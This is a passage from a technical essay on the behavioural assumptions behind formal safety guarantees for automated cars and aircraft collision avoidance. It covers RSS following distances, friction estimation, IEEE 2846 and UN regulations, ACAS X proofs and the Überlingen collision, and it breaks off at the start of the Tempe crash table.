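The proof shows why an abrupt switch is dangerous. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, B is 8 m/s², and the response time and acceleration are as before. The follower needs a gap of 33 metres on a dry road with μ at 0.8, and 173 metres on snow with μ at 0.2. If it is keeping the 33-metre gap and detects the snow only when its wheels touch it, the follower is suddenly 140 metres too close. The induction assumes that the follower starts to respond as soon as the gap becomes too short, so the proof no longer guarantees its safety.

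The 33 metres would be enough if the follower slowed to about 13 metres per second before reaching the snow. Even braking at a moderate 4 m/s² on the dry road would take only 57 metres, but the car would need advance warning of the snow.

### Reading the road surface from a camera

In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to provide this warning with a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text. Every two seconds, the model uses an image from the car's front camera to classify the road surface as dry, wet or snowy. It also classifies the weather, time of day and artificial lighting. A table assigns each surface a friction coefficient (0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, respectively), which sets b in the RSS formula. Poor visibility adds a margin to the gap. A conventional controller then steers, accelerates and brakes within these limits 20 times a second.

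The lead car's braking limit is a separate value that doesn't fall when the friction reading does. This is cautious, but it covers the case where the lead car reaches a cleared patch of road and can brake harder.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one group of tests, the car followed a leader that suddenly braked to a stop. The adaptive system succeeded in all 54 runs, while the same controller with its values fixed for a dry road in good visibility succeeded in 44. Nine of the ten failures were on snow, where the fixed controller braked and steered too hard for the surface and left its lane. It rarely had trouble stopping behind the leader, so the results are good evidence for adapting to friction when steering but weaker evidence for adapting the following distance. Each run used a single type of surface, so the tests did not cover driving from dry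 road onto snow.

The model misidentified the road surface in six of 1,056 test images, an error rate of about 0.6%. At one reading every two seconds, that rate would produce about ten wrong readings an hour. Confusing a wet road with a dry one may matter little on a given drive, but mistaking snow for a dry road would reduce the required gap in the example from 173 metres to 33. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and the researchers say they still have to deal with differences in how real roads look. The model has no category for ice, so it would have to classify a frozen, snow-free road as something else.

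According to Yang and colleagues, a formal safety model bounds the car's motion "at all times". The RSS argument holds for whatever friction value the system enters, but it protects the car only if the real road has at least that much grip. The proof now depends on a neural network's estimate of friction from a photograph, rather than on a fixed worst case chosen by an engineer.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) includes this condition in its problem statement. Its safety filter for racing cars changes the driver's commands only as much as needed to satisfy a safety certificate for a given track shape and level of grip. If the filter receives the wrong level of grip, it applies a certificate that doesn't match the actual road.

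Another option is to guarantee a probability of safety rather than certainty. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) estimates friction while the car is moving and updates the safety limits to match. In its experiments, a controller that always assumed the worst friction was very likely to stay safe but drove slowly even on good roads. An ordinary controller was fast but often unsafe on wet or icy roads. The adaptive controller remained safe while driving faster than the worst-case one. Koopman and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of guarantee, but its advantage is that the stated result includes the uncertainty about friction.

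### Learning the other limits

Friction affects how well the follower can brake, but the formula also needs B, the limit on how hard the leader can brake. *SafeCast* (2025) infers RSS values such as maximum acceleration and braking from the recorded movements of other vehicles. It uses them to train a program that predicts where traffic will go, so no safety proof depends on them. They would be a poor basis for a proof, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes has shown only that they can brake at least that hard, and B has to cover an emergency stop they haven't yet made.

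The response time can also vary. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider a car that sends some of its computing to a nearby server over a mobile network. This saves energy and computing power on board but lengthens the response time. In 500 simulation runs, they measured how long the car took to react to an object that suddenly appeared. They used the 99th percentile as the limit on response time, 0.319 seconds with on-board computing and 0.450 seconds with the server.

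In the 25-metres-per-second example, with b at 4 and B at 8 m/s², these times correspond to gaps of 51 and 56 metres. Switching back to on-board computing takes about 0.05 seconds, so the car needs 53 metres to switch and respond. When the gap is between 53 and 56 metres, the car is in a state the researchers call "guarded", in which it keeps using the server but prepares its own computer to take over. If the gap shrinks further, the car switches and brakes.

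In eight drives on public roads in Ulm, Germany, the guarded state allowed the car to avoid an unnecessary switch seven times and to prepare for a necessary one six times. In four other cases the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, leaving no time to prepare. The researchers had lengthened the response times to make such situations more common, so these counts don't show how often they would occur in normal driving.

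The RSS proof requires the car never to exceed its response time, but by definition about one response in a hundred exceeds the 99th percentile. Dehler and colleagues' system updates ten times a second, so they calculate that this would happen on average once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next update, a tenth of a second later, will very probably be on time. In the example, a delay of a tenth of a second adds about four metres to the gap the car needs. This is reasonable if delays are isolated, but they also note that heavy traffic can slow the whole system. Several late responses in a row would then be most likely on a crowded road, where the car in front is also more likely to brake.

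## Writing assumptions about road users into standards and law

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide what a self-driving car may assume about other drivers. In April 2022, an IEEE working group took a step in that direction with IEEE 2846, an industry standard on the assumptions automated vehicles make about other road users. The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase lawyers also use in deciding whether someone should have guarded against a danger. IEEE slides from January 2022, which present the nearly final draft, define the phrase as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

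Like RSS, the standard starts from the assumptions human drivers make about each other. It is meant to let automated cars make similar assumptions, but stated openly and in measurable terms.

### Limits without numbers

The working group began with a set of common driving situations. For each one, it identified which movements of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and other road users could affect safety, and set a limit on each. The slides include these examples.

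| Situation of the automated car | What it limits about the other road user |
|---|---|
| Following someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving alongside someone | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Being followed | Greatest acceleration, least braking, response time |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | Greatest acceleration, least braking, drift within the lane |
| Approaching someone who is crossing | Speed, rate of turning, response time |

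Braking has an upper limit in one row and a lower limit in others because a vehicle in front is dangerous if it brakes harder than expected, and a vehicle behind is dangerous if it brakes less hard.

Each limit is a short formula such as v(t) ≤ v_max, which means that the road user's speed never exceeds a maximum. Developers must take the limit into account and choose the value of v_max themselves, which may differ between roads or countries. The standard sets no pass mark for tests. IEEE states that the standard does not cover errors in perceiving or predicting other road users and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

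One of the slides describes IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. This overstates what the standard does, because the risk depends largely on the values developers choose. A developer could follow the standard with the maximum speed, v_max, set to either a slow walk or a sprint.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

In the crossing scenario, the automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing with someone on it, near it or just stepping onto it. If there are traffic lights, the person may be ignoring them. The slides set limits on how fast the person moves forward, how quickly they change direction and how long they take to respond.

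Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 23 metres to stop, so 23 metres from the crossing is the last point from which it can stop in time. If it is five metres long and keeps its speed, it will clear the crossing two seconds after that point. It can safely drive on only if nobody could get into its path within those two seconds.

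The answer depends on v_max. The working group reviewed 30 technical documents for a companion paper, IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022). The slides list some of the pedestrian speeds the group found. The last column shows how close to the car's path a person would have to be for the car to stop.

| Assumed top speed | Origin of the figure | Distance covered in two seconds |
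|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average at a crossing without lights | 3 m |
| 1.9 m/s | Average in another study of a crossing | 4 m |
| 4.6 m/s | Fastest jaywalker in one study | 9 m |
| 12.4 m/s | Highest speed listed, for a running jaywalker | 25 m |

The highest figure is roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. A car designed for it would have to slow down for anyone within 25 metres of its path, and in a town centre there is nearly always someone that close. A car designed for 1.5 m/s would drive much more freely, but about half the people at that crossing probably walk faster than the average. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't settle which speed to use, because sprinting across a road is technically possible and the definition doesn't specify how often something must happen for its rate to be credible.

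The limit on how fast a pedestrian can turn matters for people walking along the pavement. Someone who walks parallel to the road at 1.5 m/s and can turn at most 90 degrees per second could get 2.5 metres closer to the car's path in two seconds, compared with 3 metres if they could turn instantly. The pedestrian's response time matters if the car relies on them to notice it and stop.

### Taking the limits from recorded traffic

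In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to measure values using almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, looked for four scenarios based on the standard and recorded how other road users moved. The researchers used the most extreme value in each scenario as the limit.

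Pedestrians crossed in front of a car 1,464 times away from any marked crossing. The fastest pedestrian moved at 8.24 m/s, about 30 kilometres per hour. The fastest of 173 crossing cyclists reached 13.13 m/s.

A maximum from a sample is a weak limit, because a larger sample would probably contain something more extreme. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population as the 1,464, they have a 1 in 1,465 chance of being the fastest yet. A fleet that met a million such pedestrians could expect nearly 700 of them to break the limit. Some of the other limits rest on far less data. Only three pedestrians walked along the road in front of a car, so the next one would have a one in four chance of slowing down more sharply than all three. Certad and colleagues warn that this limit may not be representative. A maximum is also the value that a single tracking error is most likely to distort.

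The bigger problem is that emergencies are rare in ordinary traffic. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was only 2.0 m/s², which is gentle. If a developer used that figure in the RSS safe-distance formula and kept the other values from the motorway example, a car following at 50 kilometres per hour would need no gap. With a figure of 10 m/s², it would need 37 metres. The lower limit for a following vehicle's braking was 0.0001 m/s², presumably because most following drivers had no reason to brake. That figure is safe to assume but useless, because it means the driver behind might not brake at all.

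The study's maximum turning rate for crossing pedestrians, 4.4 degrees per second, looks like a mistake, because at that rate it would take 20 seconds to turn a corner. A car that relied on this figure would calculate that the person on the pavement could get only 23 centimetres closer in two seconds. The video has 25 frames per second, so if the program measured the change from one frame to the next, the true figure would be a more plausible 110 degrees per second.

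The working group has since written guidance on choosing values, IEEE 3321, a recommended practice that IEEE approved in December 2024 and published in April 2025. It explains how to find reasonable values for a situation, update them as the situation changes, and check them by examining how the safety model behaves with them (IEEE, 2025). For example, a developer might assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van could run, then lower the assumed top speed once the car detects someone with a walking frame. The published summary describes these methods but does not mention a table of values.

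An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, covers more scenarios and more types of road user. IEEE published it in May 2026, despite the 2025 in its number (IEEE, 2026).

### What the law assumes

Regulators have been more willing to use numbers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation first came into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties. It forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and specifies several cases in detail.

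The regulation counts any braking by the automated car above 5.0 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The IEEE slides misread this figure as a legal definition of what is reasonably foreseeable when following another car. In fact, the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a car in front that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too closely. A developer who took 5.0 m/s² as the limit for the car in front would calculate a gap of only 55 metres in the motorway example, compared with 86 metres for a limit of 10 m/s².

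A German regulation for autonomous vehicles uses that higher limit. As quoted in the slides, it lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². This holds for almost every car on the road, but not in the cases of unusually good tyres or falling boulders that Koopman and colleagues described.

When a slower car cuts in, the UN regulation requires the system to avoid a collision only if there is enough room to respond within 0.35 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s². For a car travelling 10 metres per second slower, that means a gap of about 12 metres. The requirement also applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the car keeps a constant speed, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

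The system must also avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h when the car is travelling at no more than 60 km/h. The pedestrian speed limit is equivalent to 1.4 m/s, which is slower than the average pedestrian in either of the crossing studies in the IEEE review. This is less of a concern because pedestrians aren't allowed on these roads, but someone walking away from a broken-down car might well walk faster than that.

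When the system is about to change lanes and detects nobody behind, it must assume that a car is approaching from just beyond the range of its sensors at 30 kilometres per hour over the speed limit, up to a maximum speed of 160. This assumption covers a good deal of speeding, but it does not cover someone driving legally at 200 on a stretch of German motorway with no speed limit.

For situations that the regulation doesn't specify, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex offers models of such a driver as guidance. In the simpler model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g over the next 0.6 seconds. Developers can simulate this driver to sort dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. The annex notes that an automated system may be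 able to prevent some crashes that the modelled driver could not.

In at least one case, the regulation requires the automated system to outperform its model of a human driver. According to the German text in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union (2021), the EU's official journal, a driver who keeps a two-second gap can avoid hitting a car that suddenly brakes at 1 g. But at 60 kilometres per hour, the regulation lets the system follow at 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. The modelled driver would need about 28 metres, so would hit the car in front. The system must avoid the collision, so it has to react faster or brake harder than the modelled driver.

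### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They must also run an audited safety management system, record safety data, and monitor and report on the cars' performance after they go on sale.

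The forum adopted two texts. One is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements. The other, a UN regulation under which countries can recognise each other's approvals, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives a date of January 2027, which fits that schedule, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

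The technical regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, contrasts this with a single performance figure that every car would have to meet. The competent human driver remains the benchmark, but manufacturers have more freedom to decide what that means. One proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would be preferred over the others. A British proposal of May 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions methods based on a reference driver and on behaviour.

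This flexibility makes sense for cars that drive in cities, where no regulator could list every situation as the lane-keeping rules try to do for motorways. But one manufacturer may assume in its safety case that pedestrians walk while another assumes that they run, and each regulator will have to judge whether the assumption is reasonable. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), published by the FIA, the international motoring federation, the FIA's Stefano Ammirati describes the UN regulations as the start of an evolving framework, not a final validation of the technology.

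### People outside the limits

There is a good case for making the values public and common to all manufacturers. If two companies both prove that their cars never hit a pedestrian, but one assumes that pedestrians move no faster than 1.5 m/s and the other assumes 4.6 m/s, the first proof is much weaker. Outsiders can't tell unless the companies publish their figures. Each company also has a commercial reason to choose the lower figure, because its cars would slow down less often. A shared minimum would remove that incentive. After a crash, it would also let investigators establish whether the pedestrian exceeded the assumed speed or the car failed at a speed it was supposed to handle.

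IEEE 2846 does only part of this, because it standardises the quantities but not their values. The working group's membership may also make it harder to agree on strict values. Its eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Pedestrians have no vote, and regulators attend only occasionally as observers. The companies have the best data and the engineers to use it, but they would also benefit from lenient limits.

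The main worry about shared limits is that engineers will stop considering anything outside them. The slides suggest using the limits to define the range of situations for virtual testing, and Certad and colleagues propose the same for their figures. If v_max is 1.5 m/s in both the proof and the tests, neither will show what the car does when a child runs into the road at 4 m/s. The people most likely to fall outside the limits are those whose movements researchers have measured least. The working group found gaps in the data for some parts of the world and for vulnerable road users other than pedestrians and cyclists.

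The lane-keeping regulation lists detailed conditions in which the system must succeed, but it sensibly imposes duties outside them too. The system must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and it may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its behaviour because a situation falls outside the listed conditions. For example, a car designed on the assumption that pedestrians walk may not be able to stop for every runner, but it should still brake. Any shared set of limits needs a similar rule, together with tests that deliberately go beyond the limits.

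The monitoring required by the new global rules could also improve the assumed values. If manufacturers recorded how often people exceeded the assumed speeds and braking rates, regulators would have measured frequencies from far more than three hours of traffic. They would still have to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it.

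## Aircraft collision avoidance: treating the other pilot as a player

The makers of a driverless car can only predict what other road users will do, but an aircraft collision avoidance system can also advise one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The pilots may not follow this advice, so a proof that the system prevents collisions depends on its assumptions about both of them.

The older system, TCAS, became mandatory on larger airliners in the United States in 1993 and in Europe in 2000. Its successor, ACAS X, comes from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Both are a last resort if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and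 Platzer, 2021) studies what ACAS X can guarantee when the other aircraft, known as the intruder, changes course.

ACAS X tracks the position and velocity of nearby aircraft and can issue 16 different advisories. All of them concern vertical speed, ranging from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more". The system chooses by looking up scores in a large table, which its designers calculated from a Markov decision process. The calculation penalizes near collisions heavily and advisories lightly, so the system issues an advisory only when the danger justifies interrupting the pilot.

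### What the system expects of a pilot

The designers expect the pilot to respond to a first advisory within five seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of g. If the system strengthens the advisory, they expect a response within three seconds and an acceleration of a third of g.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating upward at a quarter of g, it reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds and has then gained 39 feet. It has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds of climbing. If the pilot takes the full five seconds to respond, that is 10.6 seconds after the advisory, and nearly half of that time is the pilot's delay.

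### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying at right angles to each other at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen, killing everyone on board, even though both aircraft had a working TCAS.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute. The descent rates below come from the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

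| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies |
| 21:35:10 | Descending at 1,870 ft/min | Descending at 1,460 ft/min, and TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:20 | Descending at 2,380 ft/min | Descending at 2,620 ft/min |
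| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend. He didn't know what TCAS had advised, and he didn't hear the Boeing's crew report their descent.

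Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. By the arithmetic above, the expected response would have moved each aircraft about 740 feet in the 36 seconds before the collision, leaving them nearly 1,500 feet apart. If the Boeing had responded and the Tupolev had flown straight on, they would still have missed each other by about 700 feet.

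TCAS could reverse its advice if a pilot did the opposite, but only under strict conditions, which its designers had added because frequent reversals would make pilots trust it less. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the direction of the new advice. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so TCAS never reversed its advice. Engineers had already developed a modification that relaxed the conditions, and Eurocontrol found that it would have triggered a reversal in time, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the new advice too.

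The BFU names two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advisory. It also blames the organisations behind the controller and the crew. The controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The rules for pilots were contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory but also described air traffic control instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions. The BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says.

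Cleaveland and colleagues call the accident a failure of TCAS. That is fair if the system includes its pilots, but the advice was good. The system failed because its design relied on both crews following the advice, and it worked poorly when one crew did the opposite.

### Where the advice is safe

Checking all of ACAS X directly is impractical because its table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, which would produce at least half a trillion cases. Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University instead worked out the set of situations in which each advisory is safe to follow, which they call the advisory's safe region.

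For an advisory to climb, they calculate the least that a pilot could do while still complying. The pilot accelerates upwards at the minimum rate a until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed V, then holds that speed. If the aircraft's vertical speed is v at the start, its height gain after t seconds is

½at² + vt while it is still accelerating, and

Vt − (V − v)²/2a after that.

The advisory is safe if, at every future moment, an aircraft on this path would be either more than 500 feet from the intruder horizontally or more than 100 feet above it. A pilot who climbs harder will be higher still, so checking this path also covers every other way to comply.

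The group's earlier proof assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates its main theorem, that no near collision ever happens if the aircraft starts in the safe region and the system issues only new advisories that pass the same test. The original test is awkward to compute because it covers every future moment. The 2026 paper carries the proof over to an equivalent test that avoids this problem.

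If two aircraft at the same height approach each other at 365 metres per second, roughly the closing speed at Überlingen, an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute is in the safe region when the intruder is more than about 2.2 kilometres away. The definition of this region assumes that the pilot responds at once. With a five-second delay, the intruder would have to be more than about 4.0 kilometres away. The safe regions of Cleaveland and colleagues also leave out the delay, so an engineer applying them to real pilots would have to add it.

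### A game against the intruder

Within seconds, the Tupolev violated the convenient assumption of straight flight. Cleaveland and colleagues instead modelled the encounter as a game in which the pilot and the intruder make independent decisions. The order of these decisions determines what each player can know.

1. The system issues an advisory. The proof lets the pilot's opponent choose it from all those that pass the safe-region test, so the result covers every such advisory.
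2. The pilot chooses a vertical acceleration, knowing the advisory but not what the intruder will do next.
3. The intruder chooses its own vertical acceleration, up to a limit c in either direction. It may change this as often as it likes before the pilot can choose again.
4. Both aircraft fly on for any length of time, and the game can repeat.

The researchers used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch applied to the safe-distance rule for cars, to prove that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing accelerations that prevents a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. ACAS X does not measure the intruder's acceleration, so the pilot has to assume the worst case. The strategy is to accelerate at a + c, where a is the minimum that the advisory requires and c is the intruder's maximum acceleration. Even if the intruder accelerates at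 c in the same direction, the pilot's acceleration relative to it is still at least a. The aircraft therefore separate at least as fast as they would if the intruder flew straight, and the old safe region still applies.

This works only if the pilot's aircraft can accelerate at a + c. Nobody could prove that an aircraft will always escape a more agile one that is free to chase it.

The new game proof covers far more intruder behaviour than the earlier proof, but its guarantee about the pilot's response is weaker. The earlier proof showed that every way of complying with a safe advisory avoids the intruder. The new one shows only that at least one response does, and the pilot has to find it.

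### What the strategy asks of the pilot

That response may require harder acceleration than any ACAS X advisory does. If the intruder can accelerate at g/8, the pilot must accelerate at 3g/8, but the system's designers expect only g/4 after a first advisory. A pilot who responded exactly as they expect would therefore not be following the winning strategy.

The strategy also depends on vertical speed relative to the intruder, whereas a real advisory gives an absolute speed. At Überlingen, 14 seconds after the first advisory, the Boeing was descending at almost exactly the advised rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The Tupolev was descending faster, so the manoeuvre did little to separate them. The BFU found that the height gap shrank when the Boeing's crew obeyed the advisory to descend faster.

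In the simplest version of the strategy, the pilot must keep accelerating at c after reaching the target speed, in case the intruder is doing the same. At an eighth of g, this would add about 4,800 feet per minute to the rate of climb in 20 seconds, far more than an airliner can normally sustain at cruising altitude. In the most advanced model, the pilot can stop accelerating on reaching the target speed and respond again only if the relative speed is about to leave an agreed band.

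If every advisory has to be safe for ever, the system must give strong advice early and often, and pilots may start to ignore it. The advanced model by Cleaveland and colleagues therefore allows an advisory that is safe for only a few seconds, as long as a later one can keep the aircraft safe from then on. The later advisory might reverse the direction, so a pilot who overreacts to the first could make the second unsafe. The proof must account for both the highest and lowest altitudes the aircraft could be at by then, so it needs an upper limit on the pilot's response as well as a lower one.

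This further assumption puts a tighter limit on the intruder's acceleration. The model requires the upper limit on acceleration to exceed a + 2c. The researchers give half of g as the usual upper limit, so if a is a quarter of g, c must be less than an eighth of g. At one point the Tupolev's flight recorder showed a vertical acceleration of 0.75 g instead of the normal 1 g, so the aircraft was accelerating downwards at about a quarter of g. With these values, the most advanced proof would not have covered the Tupolev's motion.

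A separate model lets the intruder change how fast it approaches horizontally, up to a maximum, but doesn't let it turn round and chase the other aircraft. No model lets the intruder manoeuvre vertically and horizontally at once, although the Tupolev did both when it turned ten degrees to the right while descending.

### What remains unproved

These theorems do not prove that ACAS X always chooses an advisory from the safe region. Its table maximises an average score that weighs rare collisions against frequent alarms, which does not guarantee such a choice every time. An advisory outside the region may still prevent a collision, for instance if the intruder flies away, but the proof does not cover it. The theorems also assume that the measured positions and speeds are correct.

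They also do not establish that pilots follow the advice. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on a Eurocontrol study of radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe. The study classified only 38% of TCAS advisories as followed. For another 58%, pilots either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), gives the share flown in the opposite direction as 34%.

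The 34% figure covers all kinds of advisory, including those that only limit how fast an aircraft may climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that for plain instructions to climb or descend, opposite reactions reached 22%, while correct responses never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even though the researchers allowed a generous margin.

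Even a careful crew can be slower than the designers expect. If the Boeing's crew at Überlingen had responded after five seconds and accelerated at a quarter of g, as the designers assumed, the aircraft would have reached the advised rate in about eight seconds. It took about 12, with one of the two pilots out of his seat, and the BFU judged that the crew had reacted correctly.

These figures undermine any proof that relies on both pilots following the advice. If each pilot followed it in two thirds of cases, independently of the other, both would do so in fewer than half of all encounters. Some pilots get no advice to follow, because Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that some aircraft fly in European airspace every day with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that warns of traffic without advising a manoeuvre. The compliance figures don't mean that most encounters nearly end in a collision,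 since many advisories turn out to be unnecessary because the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. Eurocontrol says its study is not well placed to determine whether safety suffers.

Better training might raise compliance, but manufacturers can also make aircraft less dependent on the pilot's response. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly the advised manoeuvre. The aircraft then handles part of the response, and engineers can test that part. Another function reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace.

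### Between enemy and ally

Treating the intruder as an opponent gives a strong guarantee, but it prepares the pilot for attacks that a real intruder would never make, because the other pilot also wants to avoid a collision. An analysis that takes this into account can justify gentler manoeuvres and fewer alarms, but its conclusions then depend on what the other pilot wants, knows and does.

Cleaveland and colleagues review two alternatives. In a study of TCAS, Lygeros and Lynch assumed that two aircraft both carrying it would end up with opposite advisories. This makes the problem much easier, but at Überlingen the aircraft collided despite receiving opposite advisories. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou assumed that the intruder moves at random and used probabilistic model checking to estimate how often various bad events would happen. Cleaveland and colleagues have good reason to find this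 assumption implausible, since pilots in an emergency act with a purpose.

The more advanced game models allow some cooperation. The pilot estimates a limit on the intruder's acceleration, which can be lower than the worst case. The two aircraft might agree on this limit, or one might announce it to the other. If the intruder exceeds it, the pilot can revise the estimate and respond. However, the strategy that the researchers proved correct uses the worst case.

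Rational verification goes further by giving every player goals of its own. It checks what happens when each player pursues those goals sensibly, rather than checking everything the players could do. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. An engineer can check whether a requirement holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. This eliminates false alarms that depend on someone acting against their own interests. The method takes a lot of computation, though, and when the goals are statements about how events unfold over time, the work can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

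Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and each pilot must climb or descend. They collide if both choose the same. The two obvious equilibria, in which one climbs and the other descends, are both safe, but if the pilots can't communicate, each may be counting on a different one. Both pilots tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better against someone who is choosing at random, and it leads to a collision half the time.

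TCAS solves this problem by giving the two pilots complementary instructions, such as telling one to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who expects the other to obey then has good reason to obey too. The Tupolev's crew wanted to avoid the Boeing, but the BFU found that their decision did not take into account that the other aircraft had very probably received the complementary advisory. An analysis that assumes both crews act sensibly would miss the collision unless it also modelled what each crew knew.

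*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* adds chance to such games. Players choose at the same time, and the outcome depends on probabilities that the engineer knows only as ranges. Like the handover models, the method assumes the worst values within those ranges. It handles players whose goals are directly opposed and players whose goals are merely different. In the second case, it looks for the equilibrium with the highest total benefit to the players. This is reasonable if something like TCAS coordinates the pilots, but pilots without such coordination may settle on an equilibrium with a lower total benefit.

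The width of the ranges can change the advice. Suppose TCAS tells the first pilot to descend and the second to climb, and the second obeys with probability p and otherwise descends. If p is between 0.7 and 0.9, the first pilot's best choice is to obey, which is safe at least 70% of the time. If p is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.9, obeying guarantees a 40% chance of safety and climbing guarantees 10%. Tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees 50%, so a solver that maximizes the worst-case chance of safety would recommend the coin toss.

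No regulator would accept that recommendation, and it would defeat itself. The calculation treats p as a fixed property of the other pilot, but p depends on what the rules tell pilots to do. If every crew tossed a coin, each would follow its advisories only about half the time. A clear rule to obey the advisories, which is what the BFU was asking for, could raise p for everyone.

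## Driverless cars on public roads: when the assumptions failed

Investigators could reconstruct the Überlingen collision because the aircraft carried recorders. Driverless cars record much more, including how the software classified each nearby object and where it predicted the object would go. Official crash reports therefore show what engineers had assumed about people, even if the assumption existed only in code. They also show which failures had other causes, such as software that misidentified its surroundings, or that identified them correctly but responded poorly.

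### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

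The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software interpreted the data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
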